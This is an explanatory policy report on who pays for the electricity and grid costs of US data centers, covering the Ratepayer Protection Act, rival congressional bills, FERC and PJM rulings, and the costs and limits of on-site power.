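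The Data Center Coalition then objected. Levi said the narrower bill would leave "everyday Americans vulnerable" to the cost of growth in other industries (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The American Iron and Steel Institute welcomed the change. Microsoft and Google had endorsed the earlier version, and neither had publicly changed its position by 22 July.

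Levi has a point about other industries, but the change would not make data centers pay more, because their obligations are the same in both versions. The coalition's main concern may be the precedent of a federal rule for one industry. It had already fought a similar state rule in Ohio. The narrower wording could also give opponents grounds to sue, according to Davidson's *House committee narrows data center energy bill* (2026).

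The objection had little effect in the House. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved the bill 52 to 0 on 21 July. The full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

### Two attempts in the Senate

Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had introduced a Senate counterpart, S. 5028, in July. Like the House bill, the Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would amend PURPA to add a standard on the "full, incremental costs" of serving large customers. It did not advance in committee. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate's energy committee, had said in June that data-center energy legislation was not "identified as a priority".

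Husted therefore tried to pass the House bill without a committee vote. On 17 September he asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected and asked for consent to pass his own mandatory bill instead. Ohio's other senator, the Republican Bernie Moreno, objected to Heinrich's request, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

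The second attempt was a formal vote on 30 September. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on whether to take up a bill, and the motion got 57, with 43 against. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that four Democrats, Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, supported it. The Senate never voted on the bill itself or on any amendment to make it mandatory.

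### Is the bill "toothless"?

Husted overstated the bill's effect when he told the Senate that it was "the only path that we can take today that will lower electricity prices". At best, the standard would prevent some future increases, and it would not remove any charge already on a bill. House committee chairman Brett Guthrie also went too far when he said that the bill "will ensure that data centers pay their own way", because that would depend on each state.

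On 17 September, Husted argued more plausibly that if people believe every new data center will raise their bills, communities will reject the centers, construction will slow, and China will gain ground. But local opponents often care more about other effects, such as the use of resources, which the bill doesn't address. Castor noted in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half, and argued that data centers could push them higher unless Congress acted.

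The best argument for the bill is that requiring a hearing can be useful even without dictating the result. A commission that has never considered the question would have to take evidence and explain its decision in writing. Consumer advocates would get a chance to make their case, which they may not have where the utility hasn't proposed a tariff. States would also keep control of retail rates.

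Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said data centers should cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". His description of the text is fair, because adoption would be optional. Consumer Reports, which welcomed the committee's vote, made the same point.

But a bill's weakness is not enough reason to vote against it. This one would not have stopped Congress from passing a mandatory law later, and at most three House Democrats opposed it. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has called for a national moratorium on data centers, yet he supported the bill as part of "a good start" while complaining that it didn't go far enough. Senate Democrats may have feared that a weak law would reduce the pressure for a strong one. That worry is reasonable, but they gave up a small gain for a stronger law they did not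 have the votes to pass.

The election mattered too. Husted and Evans were both in close races, and Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, was attacking his support for data centers. Each party plausibly accused the other of political motives. Majority Leader John Thune said Democrats wanted to deny Republicans "another win in an election year". Democrats dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

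### Bills that would make data centers pay

Heinrich's alternative would require large customers, including the biggest AI companies, to pay for the grid infrastructure they need. In return, they would get reliable transmission service, which might make the requirement easier to accept.

The *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), or H.R. 8033, is much more forceful. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced it in the House on 20 March, the day the White House released the Framework. Ninety days after enactment, FERC would have the "sole authority" to approve the retail rates that most investor-owned utilities charge data centers above 50 megawatts. State commissions would continue to set everyone else's rates. FERC and the state commissions would have to divide a single utility's costs without counting any cost twice or leaving any out.

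FERC would have to include in those rates the full cost of building or upgrading power lines to connect data centers. The rates would also cover lines and power plants that keep the grid reliable as data centers' demand grows. Utilities could not shift any of these costs to other customers, and a violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Two days at the maximum penalty would equal the $20 million a year that the data center underpaid in the example of the $500 million upgrade.

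Both the 300-megawatt and the 90-megawatt campus would be above the threshold. But the threshold applies to buildings that share a single grid connection, so a developer might avoid it by giving each building its own connection. The bill also exempts many cooperatives, city- and state-owned utilities, the Tennessee Valley Authority, federal power agencies and the main Texas grid. The Texas exemption is a large gap because developers want to connect so many data centers there.

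Where the bill does apply, it could charge data centers too much, because it refers to "full costs" without the word "incremental". If a utility would have spent $300 million of the $500 million anyway, the data center might still owe the full $500 million. The same could happen with a power plant that the utility needed partly for new homes. The bill also doesn't clearly cover PJM's capacity price, because it assigns data centers the costs of building and upgrading, which don't include a higher auction price for an existing plant.

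H.R. 8033 would also stop courts from enforcing nondisclosure agreements about data-center construction against elected officials and commission a study of noise, air pollution and water use, which the Framework's recommendations leave out.

Some Republicans also want a mandatory law. Byron Donalds of Florida introduced H.R. 9777, the *Protecting Ratepayers Act* (2026), in July. The bill would bar the companies it covers from building or operating a data center unless all of its power, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid and its water came from outside the public system. The rule would take effect after 180 days and apply to both existing and new data centers. Few could build their own power plants that quickly, so many would have to shut down. Other customers would then lose whatever those data centers had been paying toward the cost of the grid.

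H.R. 9655, the *Fair Allocation of Infrastructure Responsibility for Data Act* (2026), would prohibit certain utilities from recovering costs associated with data centers. But it would do this through another PURPA standard, which states could presumably decline to adopt too.

### After the election

The election did not revive the Ratepayer Protection Act, and by early December there was no sign of another Senate vote. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the House would have to vote on it again.

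The standard could still become law as part of a larger package. Thune said in September that a return to the bill depended on how quickly the Senate got through other business, including a possible deal on energy permitting. House committee Republicans were also assembling the POWER Act, a package of 19 energy bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*.

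A new Congress might prefer a stricter bill. Before the election, CREFC, a commercial real estate finance group, said in *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill* that Pallone would probably chair the House committee if Democrats won the chamber. But a stricter bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, where each party blocked the other's version in September.

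## What can federal energy regulators do about data-center costs?

FERC can change how utilities share the cost of the interstate grid, but only the states can decide how to divide that cost between data centers' and households' bills. In June 2026, FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for data centers or change them. The operators responded with proposals in November, but none of the new protections against cost shifts is in force yet in PJM.

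### Where federal authority ends

Suppose a data center asks its utility for 300 megawatts. The state commission approves the retail price and contract terms. But the regional grid also has to carry more power, so engineers have to study whether the existing lines can do that. If the lines can't, the cost of upgrading them goes into federally regulated transmission rates.

In *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), its June order to PJM, FERC claimed exclusive authority over that study process because the results directly affect transmission rates. It left states in charge of power plants, local distribution lines, where developers may build, and retail sales, including which companies may supply a data center.

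Under these rules, the transmission customer is usually the utility, not the data center. FERC can make the utility pay for an upgrade, but the state commission decides which of the utility's customers will reimburse it, except where state law or the utility allows a large customer to buy transmission service directly.

### The Energy Department's request

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used his legal power to propose rules to FERC, arguing that the commission has jurisdiction over connecting large loads directly to the interstate transmission system. His proposal for facilities of 20 megawatts or more would have standardized the deposits that developers pay for studies, had engineers study data centers together with power plants, and charged each new large load the full cost of its network upgrades, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise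 or justify interconnection rules*.

FERC had historically avoided regulating how customers connect to the grid. The Energy Department said its approach would not infringe on the states' authority over retail sales or power plant sites, but state regulators opposed the expansion of FERC's role. FERC opened a docket, RM26-4, and received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties.

### Data centers at power plants

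FERC was already working on the narrower question of co-location, in which a data center connects to a power plant on the plant's side of its grid connection. Some developers wanted to do this partly because PJM was slow to connect new customers and new plants, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. But PJM had no clear rules for co-location.

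On 18 December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules "unjust and unreasonable", a finding it must make before it can replace them. One problem was that PJM offered no suitable service to customers willing to limit how much power they took from the grid. Ordinary network service lets a customer draw its full demand at any time, so PJM has to plan lines for all of it.

FERC ordered three alternatives. Until the upgrades for full service are ready, a customer can take interim service that PJM may interrupt. A customer can also contract permanently for a fixed number of megawatts, on either a firm or an interruptible basis. A 300-megawatt data center that gets 250 megawatts from the plant next door could contract for 50 from the grid if it installs controls that hold it to that limit. PJM would then have to plan for 50 megawatts instead of 300. In *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, Foley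 & Lardner expects the interim service to get data centers running sooner.

FERC also objected to "netting", in which a utility subtracts a customer's on-site generation from the demand that determines its transmission charges. PJM had allowed unlimited netting. A data center that used 200 megawatts and generated all of it on site could add nothing to its utility's transmission bill, even if it relied on the grid whenever a turbine failed. Other customers would pay for the lines kept available to serve it.

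FERC revisited the order on 18 June 2026. It still found the netting rules unreasonable but dropped the requirement that customers with behind-the-meter generation take full network service, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). It also accepted PJM's proposal to set the threshold for netting at 50 megawatts, not counting backup generators. Some customers complained about the cost, and FERC answered that it had to weigh their concerns against reliability and the risk of cost shifts, according to the National Law Review.

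Several parties argued that states have jurisdiction over parts of co-location, especially where a data center gets retail power behind the meter. FERC replied that a power plant's connection to the interstate grid is under federal jurisdiction even when a data center is located behind that connection (JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*).

The December order could reduce unnecessary spending on power lines, but it contained no findings on PJM's capacity market (Troutman Energy Report, 2025). It therefore did not address the capacity price, which is the largest measured effect of data centers on household bills.

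### Six orders instead of one rule

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate "show cause" orders to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of adopting the Energy Department's national rule. These operators run the grid in the Mid-Atlantic, the Midwest, the Great Plains, California, New England and New York. Each had 60 days to defend its existing rules or explain how it would fix them, and could ask for up to 90 more days.

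FERC issued separate orders because the operators plan their grids differently and it wanted solutions that fit each region. In PJM, for example, the utilities that own the lines do many of the studies themselves. Separate orders also put the burden on the operators to respond quickly, and let FERC rely on its existing authority over transmission rates, which avoided a dispute over the broader powers Wright had proposed. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped this would reassure the states, but her colleague David LaCerte said FERC would use the rest of its transmission authority "if our hand is forced".

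This approach has drawbacks. Chang noted that restrictions on private communications would limit informal discussions between FERC and state regulators while the cases were open. White & Case questions whether comments on a national rule provide enough evidence to condemn a particular operator's rules. The orders also leave out regions without an operator, though FERC kept docket RM26-4 open and could still act in those regions.

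FERC's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough* divides the reforms into five categories: studies of new large loads, cost transparency and cost shifting, co-location, services for flexible customers, and power plants built near data centers.

FERC suggested a study threshold of 50 megawatts for customers connecting above 69 kilovolts, which would cover fewer customers than Wright's 20-megawatt threshold. It thought a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants could have to pay a non-refundable fee, make larger commitments as the study progressed, and disclose similar requests they had made elsewhere. The disclosures should help forecasters avoid counting the same data center several times. Engineers would also have to consider cheaper alternatives to new lines, such as equipment that adjusts a line's limit to the weather, and explain any rejection.

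The co-location reforms would bring other regions closer to PJM's new rules. FERC told grid operators in those regions to limit netting and to base charges for two services, regulation and black start, on a data center's total consumption, including the power it gets on site. Regulation keeps supply and demand balanced from moment to moment, and black start restarts the grid after a blackout. A data center benefits from both even when it draws no power from the grid.

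FERC also wants to offer the interim and fixed-limit services to flexible data centers without an on-site power plant. If a data center can cut its power use when lines are full, the utility may not need to build as much. Chang supported exploring this but warned that it meant running the grid "tighter", with possible risks to reliability.

The last category covers a new power plant within about two substations of the data center it serves. If the plant's output follows the data center's demand hour by hour, little power travels across the wider grid, and engineers may need to study only the local effects. FERC had approved a similar process in January for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the Great Plains grid operator.

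### Making cost shifts visible

One of the two remedies FERC proposed for cost shifts is better information. PJM already publishes the cost of transmission projects, but its lists don't appear to show which local upgrades were needed because of large loads, so a state commission that wants to charge data centers for those upgrades has trouble finding the right amount. The chair of Iowa's commission told FERC that if states can't see what is driving a cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer".

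FERC suggested that PJM post a searchable list of these upgrades and their estimated costs. This would help states like Virginia and Ohio, which already have separate terms for data centers. It would help less in states whose commissions don't plan to treat data centers differently.

The other remedy is a standard "cost recovery agreement" between the transmission customer, the owner of the lines and PJM. The customer would owe a minimum payment, backed by collateral, even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. FERC said it was encouraged by the Pledge, but it did not treat the companies' promises as a substitute for this agreement.

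### Who would pay for a $500 million upgrade?

The $500 million upgrade used in earlier examples costs $50 million a year. Assume it is a local project for a 300-megawatt data center that buys its power from the local utility. Existing customers in the area have a combined peak demand of 9,700 megawatts and pay $970 million a year for transmission, or $100,000 per megawatt. (These figures are invented.)

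PJM's existing rules add the cost of a local upgrade to the rate that everyone in the area pays. The total rises to $1,020 million. If the data center opens and uses 300 megawatts at the peak, total demand is 10,000 megawatts and the rate becomes $102,000. The utility pays $30.6 million on the data center's behalf, and everyone else pays $19.4 million more than before. If the data center never opens, everyone else pays the upgrade's full $50 million cost.

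The effect of FERC's agreement depends on how PJM calculates the minimum payment.

| Rules | Paid on the data center's behalf each year | Extra cost for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules, data center opens | $30.6 million | $19.4 million |
| Existing rules, data center never opens | Nothing | $50 million |
| Agreement based on the ordinary rate, whether or not it opens | $30.6 million | $19.4 million |
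| Agreement based on the cost of the upgrade, whether or not it opens | $50 million | Nothing |

The June order could support either kind of agreement. FERC wrote that the payment should be "commensurate with the costs incurred", which suggests $50 million. But it also said the minimum should depend on how many megawatts the customer requested, which could mean $30.6 million. Chang has warned that payments "untethered" from the actual cost of serving a data center may not protect other customers. Commissioner Lindsay See, however, said the orders continue FERC's policy of putting most upgrade costs into the rate that most customers share. If that policy prevails, the agreement will protect other customers if the data center never arrives, but they could still pay more if it does. Wright's 100% rule would have made the data center pay for the full upgrade.

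The utility owes the payment under FERC's agreement, so even a full payment might not come from the data center. Without a suitable state tariff or contract, the utility could try to recover the money from households.

A state tariff has the opposite weakness, since it may not protect customers of other utilities. Suppose the data center never opens but owes its utility minimum payments under a tariff like Ohio's. A rural cooperative that shares the same transmission lines and accounts for 5% of existing demand would still owe an extra $2.5 million a year unless the utility used those payments to reduce everyone's transmission rate. FERC expects utilities to credit payments under the new agreements this way. Households and cooperatives therefore need both a federal rule that divides the cost fairly among utilities and a state rule that makes the data center pay its utility.

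Neither would change how PJM divides the cost of regional lines among states. Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's rural cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in Dominion's territory, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC said the new agreements were not meant to change its existing methods for regional projects, so customers in other states would keep paying part of that cost.

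### What each side wants

State regulators generally want FERC's help with transmission costs but not its supervision of retail customers. Kansas's commission told FERC that its own large-load plan makes big customers pay a minimum toward transmission, but can't protect Kansans from paying for regional lines built for data centers that never appear anywhere in the region. This gives even the states a good reason to support federal action.

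Utilities disagree about data-center costs. Several that own transmission lines, including AES Ohio and companies owned by Exelon, have filed voluntary agreements with large customers at FERC. AES Ohio promised to count Amazon's payments toward its transmission costs so that other customers would benefit. The Transmission Access Policy Study Group, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines, replied that FERC should not rely on voluntary deals. AEP is more concerned about supply and warned that prices could rise if data centers connect faster than power plants do.

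Data-center developers mostly want speed and predictable rules. The Data Center Coalition and Google support studying data centers together with nearby power plants, and Oracle said that getting enough energy was one of its most significant sources of delay. Amazon and Microsoft favor clear requirements that would discourage speculative applications. Such rules would benefit both companies, because developers that can afford a deposit would no longer wait behind those that can't.

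Consumer advocates want more disclosure. Ohio's official consumer advocate argued that customers have "a right to know" who is asking for large connections and how the costs could reach them. The data FERC proposed would show the upgrades and total demand in each area but might not name the companies.

### PJM's plan to cut off some data centers first

Better cost sharing would not solve PJM's shortage of power plants. PJM's market monitor thought PJM should connect large data centers only when it could serve them reliably, and asked FERC to rule that PJM had the authority to make them wait. FERC refused on 23 March 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown PJM's rules to be unreasonable or in violation of any requirement, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) and NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*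 (2026).

PJM proposed a compromise it called "connect and manage". According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), a new data center could connect without bringing new power supply, but PJM would cut its power first when the grid ran short. Under PJM's January outline, the cuts would come even before PJM called on customers that had signed up to reduce their use in a shortage. A data center that brought enough new capacity would not be cut first.

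The plan would have made households less likely to lose power because of a data center that had added demand but no supply. It might also have lowered their bills if PJM had stopped buying capacity for data centers that it could switch off.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The jurisdictional objection makes sense because a data center is usually a retail customer, and deciding which retail customers lose power first looks much like setting the terms of retail service. The discrimination objection resembles the industry's complaint about Ohio's tariff, since two data centers of the same size could get different treatment on the same grid.

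FERC has been much more willing to approve limits that customers choose. In June, it let SPP offer large loads interruptible service for up to seven years while new supply or lines are under construction. SPP's customers request that service, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed cuts on some new data centers.

The rejection leaves the issue largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The shortage is regional, so if Virginia required its data centers to shut down first, customers in Maryland and Ohio would share the benefit, but only Virginia would risk losing the investment. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

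### An emergency purchase of power supply

PJM also planned a "reliability backstop," a purchase of extra capacity outside its regular auctions. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states had asked for this in January. They wanted PJM to offer new power plants 15 years of price certainty. They also wanted it to charge the cost to utilities and other suppliers serving new data centers that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to accept power cuts.

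This would have put the cost closer to the data centers, but PJM still could not control retail bills. When PJM filed the plan in the summer, it said the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers from cost shifts, Howland reported. In September FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM postponed the purchase, which it had planned to open on 30 September (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

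The Energy Department then joined the case with a rare filing. It urged PJM to track whether each data center opened, shrank or was canceled, so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

By November the purchase had become much smaller. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, down from an initial target of 6,800 (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). If PJM had bought the full amount in the fall, customers could have spent up to 15 years paying for more than ten times the capacity they needed. The lower forecasts also strengthen the consumer advocates' case for postponing the regular capacity auction in December.

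### The November proposals

The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November, about when a 90-day extension of FERC's original deadline would have expired. PJM's was the most sweeping. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

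Reviewing power plants and data centers together could avoid unnecessary construction. Currently, PJM may study a power plant without counting a data center about to open nearby, and conclude that the plant's output will overload the lines. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that this had made upgrades too expensive and ended a project that could have served growing demand nearby.

But a year is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a large load, and SPP already has a 90-day process. PJM's proposal may therefore suit power plants, which already wait years to connect, better than data centers. A data-center developer would have to either wait for the review or start construction without knowing what its connection would cost.

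SPP also lets a data center avoid the wait by starting on interruptible service while a nearby plant goes through its own faster study. The developer must first pay a $10,000 application fee and a deposit of $100,000, or $300,000 if the project needs a more detailed electrical study. Like Ohio's study fee, these sums would probably deter only the least serious applicants. The minimum payments and collateral in FERC's proposed agreements should be a stronger test of commitment, because they would put much more of a developer's or utility's money at risk.

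## Does on-site power protect other customers?

On-site power protects other customers only to the extent that the data center can run without the grid. A site with no grid connection adds nothing to the cost of shared power lines or to the capacity price, though it can still make gas and generating equipment more expensive for everyone. But most developers eventually want a connection, and a data center that relies on the grid for backup may need the same power lines as one that buys all its electricity from the utility.

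### Four arrangements

A data center that runs its own generators behind the meter can also keep a grid connection. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compares two hypothetical 1,000-megawatt data centers, each with 1,200 megawatts of generators. The first may draw up to 1,000 megawatts from the grid, and the second only 250. If every generator failed, the first would keep running, while the second would have to find 750 megawatts elsewhere or shut down most of its computers.

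A developer can also build beside an existing power plant. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved this arrangement for a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County. A data center like this may have no grid line of its own, but it is still connected to the grid through the plant.

Many developers run a temporary power plant, known as bridge power, until the utility connects them to the grid. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gas generators with a combined capacity of 366 megawatts for its first five years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey for the data company Cleanview. The local utility will then probably ask for approval to connect the generators to its system.

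A fully off-grid site has no grid connection, even for emergencies. Joule Capital Partners plans one in Utah that would start with 455 megawatts of gas engines.

### What the equipment costs

Large gas plants built by utilities are usually combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. These plants waste little fuel but take years to get. Data-center developers have instead turned to piston engines, "aeroderivative" turbines adapted from jet engines, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. One developer, Crusoe, ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

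The delivery times and equipment prices below come mainly from Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), and the costs per megawatt-hour from its sequel, *The marathon* (2026). The price of aeroderivative turbines and their longer delivery times come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

| Source of power | Time from order to power | Price per kilowatt of capacity | Cost per megawatt-hour over five years |
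|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | From 90 days | $3,000–4,000 | No figure |
| Gas engines | 1–2 years | $1,700–2,000 | $107 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 1–3 years | $1,700–2,000 | $106 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3–7 years | $2,300–2,500 | $101 |
| Grid supply | 3–7 years | Not applicable | $86 (average industrial price) |

Over five years, on-site gas power costs $15 to $21 more per megawatt-hour than the average industrial customer pays, and the gap can be much wider. Rabobank's earlier study estimated on-site gas at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour and grid power at $90 to $95, assuming a site needs 40 to 65% more equipment than its demand would suggest.

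Over longer periods, the estimates conflict. Rabobank calculates that the cost of power from a combined-cycle plant falls to about $55 per megawatt-hour by its fifteenth year, well below the grid price, while engines need a major rebuild about every ten years and their cost never falls below $74. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) concludes that no on-site technology is cheaper than the grid. Its combined-cycle plant generates power for $47, but the complete site costs about $114, including standby charges, compared with $92 for grid supply. Curcio's comparison seems closer to what a developer would pay, at least if it wants the grid as backup.

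Solar panels and batteries take about two years to install. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) modeled a large off-grid site in sunny West Texas and estimated a cost of $270 per megawatt-hour for the better of two designs. The cost is high because the owner has to buy enough panels and batteries to get through the longest cloudy spell. Even so, when the analysis included the value of starting earlier, solar with batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if gas plants took three years instead of four. Developers don't seem persuaded, since gas makes up more than 80% of planned on-site capacity. The model also relies on electrical equipment that nobody yet makes at scale.

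Nuclear power will come later, if it comes. Rabobank expects less than two gigawatts of small modular reactors, for all uses, before 2033.

### How much equipment does an off-grid site need?

Suppose an off-grid data center needs up to 500 megawatts, including cooling, and must keep running with its two largest generators out of service, one for repairs and one after a sudden failure. The total generating capacity it must install depends heavily on the size of each generator.

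| Generator | Needed for 500 megawatts | With two spares | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-megawatt engine | 200 | 202 | 505 megawatts |
| 34-megawatt aeroderivative turbine | 15 | 17 | 578 megawatts |
| 400-megawatt heavy turbine | 2 | 4 | 1,600 megawatts |

This is one reason developers like small machines. But two spares among 202 engines would be far too few in practice. If each engine were out of service 5% of the time, about ten would be out on an average day, and the site would need at least 211 to have 200 running. Turbines also lose output in hot weather. At the 40 to 65% margin that Rabobank uses, the site would have 700 to 825 megawatts of engines, or 280 to 330 machines, costing roughly $1.2 billion to $1.65 billion.

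It would also need batteries, because computers training an AI model can change their demand faster than an engine or turbine can follow. At xAI's first Memphis data center, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth them. Liberty Energy, a power supplier, says its data-center clients have, on average, half as much battery capacity as gas capacity. That ratio would mean at least 350 megawatts of batteries here.

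These spares would not help if the gas stopped, so the owner would also want a second pipeline or fuel stored on site. The engines would burn about 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, based on a contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe.

The grid provides reliable power more cheaply than on-site generation because thousands of customers share its backup capacity. Pandey and colleagues found that the grid was available 99.93% of the time over the past decade, which amounts to about six hours of outages a year. Newkirk and colleagues designed their off-grid sites for 99% availability, which allows up to 88 hours a year without full power. Having a grid connection as well as on-site power matters more to a company answering customers' questions than to one training a model, which can save its progress and resume after an interruption.

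### Does on-site power speed up construction?

The White House's first claim is right for developers who can get equipment and gas. A grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven years, while xAI had its first chips running in Memphis about four months after work on the site began.

The extra cost of on-site power hardly matters to a company in a hurry to open a data center. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of computing in Vineland, New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would bring in $5.8 billion a year. At Rabobank's prices, on-site power would cost that site $22 million to $329 million a year more than grid power, at most about 6% of its revenue. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a similar range of 2 to 6%.

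But on-site power can be hard to deliver on schedule. Seven of the Vineland project's nine stages depended on a gas plant due to start in 2026, but Nebius struggled to get an air permit for the plant and has since switched to fuel cells. In New Mexico, the pipeline for a large Oracle and OpenAI site was due to enter service on 15 August 2026, but it still had no approved route when that date passed. Heavy turbines ordered now won't arrive until after 2030.

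Little of the planned on-site power is running yet. Thomas counted about 90 gigawatts of planned on-site generation at 59 US data centers, of which only about 2 gigawatts were running by mid-2026. Three-quarters of the running capacity belonged to xAI. Of the 90 gigawatts, another 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had been announced or was at an early stage. In March, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported a similar gap worldwide, with 2 gigawatts running and about 114 planned.

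Thomas expects around 3 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic, counting 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, although they concede that some buyers have no site for their turbines and hope to resell them. S&P Global, cited by Rabobank, forecasts 22 to 32 gigawatts by 2030, about a quarter of new data-center capacity. If that is right, most new data centers will still depend on the grid, and faster permits for on-site power will do little for the grid's other customers.

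### Who pays for the backup?

The second claim, that on-site power makes the grid more reliable, depends on what happens when the on-site generators stop. If a 1,000-megawatt data center has full grid backup and its own plant fails, the grid may suddenly have to supply another 1,000 megawatts. The utility has to keep lines ready for that, and someone has to keep power plants ready. The worst time would be a cold spell that interrupts gas supplies, because the data center's generators and the grid's gas plants could lose fuel at the same time.

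Those lines cost $100 million a year at the earlier hypothetical transmission rate of $100,000 per megawatt. With unlimited netting, which FERC has rejected in PJM, the data center could leave other customers to pay the whole amount. With a firm limit of 250 megawatts, it would owe $25 million a year and the utility could build less transmission.

On-site generators can also help the grid. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator disconnect customers above 75 megawatts when power is short. A data center with its own generators can keep running while disconnected, and the power it would have used goes to other customers. This is the best case for the White House's claim, but it depends on a rule or contract that requires the data center to disconnect when asked. The Pledge's promise to make backup generators available "whenever possible" is weaker than such a requirement.

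### If the plant was already there

A data center beside an existing plant saves on power lines, but it takes supply that other customers were using. If the Freestone data center runs at full power, 339 of the plant's 1,099 megawatts are left for the grid. To address the risk of blackouts, Texas regulators attached a condition to the two deals of this kind that they had approved by May 2026. Within 30 minutes of an order from the grid operator, the data center has to cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant has to return its full output to the grid.

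That does more to protect reliability than to keep prices down. In an ordinary hour, the grid operator has to replace the missing 760 megawatts with power from more expensive plants. In PJM, if a plant stopped selling 760 megawatts of capacity, the effect on the auction would be much the same as adding 760 megawatts of demand.

A data center of the same size with an ordinary grid connection would use up just as much supply, so the arrangement is no worse for other customers in that respect. But a company that uses it can hardly say it has brought its own power.

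### When the temporary plant is no longer needed

Bridge power keeps a data center's costs away from other customers while the site stays off the grid. Once it connects, it needs the same lines and substations as any other large customer, so the state still needs a good tariff in place by then.

The delay helps because it gives the utility several years to build, and because a running data center is a much safer basis for a forecast than one that exists only in an application. If the generators stay as backup, the site can also use them when the grid is short of power. But many suppliers rent out their equipment under contracts that allow early termination, and they may move it to the next customer. The data center would then add hundreds of megawatts of demand to the grid without adding any supply.

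Rabobank says bridge projects make up most of the planned on-site capacity, so most of that capacity postpones the question of who pays.

### Off-grid sites and the price of gas

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) points out that the owner of an on-site plant bears the risk that it breaks down. If the site is off-grid, the owner also pays for its own backup. A new off-grid plant takes no supply from the grid, but it doesn't make the grid more reliable either, because it has no connection through which to help in a shortage. This leaves the grid roughly as it was, which is better for other customers than adding the same demand to a region short of power.

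Other customers also miss out on what the data center might have paid toward existing lines. In a region with spare capacity, those payments could have lowered their bills a little.

Gas use is harder to keep separate from other customers, because off-grid sites buy gas in the same market as utilities and households. If all 22 to 32 gigawatts of capacity expected by 2030 ran on gas at full power, they would burn about 4 to 6 billion cubic feet a day, or roughly 4 to 6% of US production. Actual use should be lower, because some generators will be spares and some sites will use other fuels.

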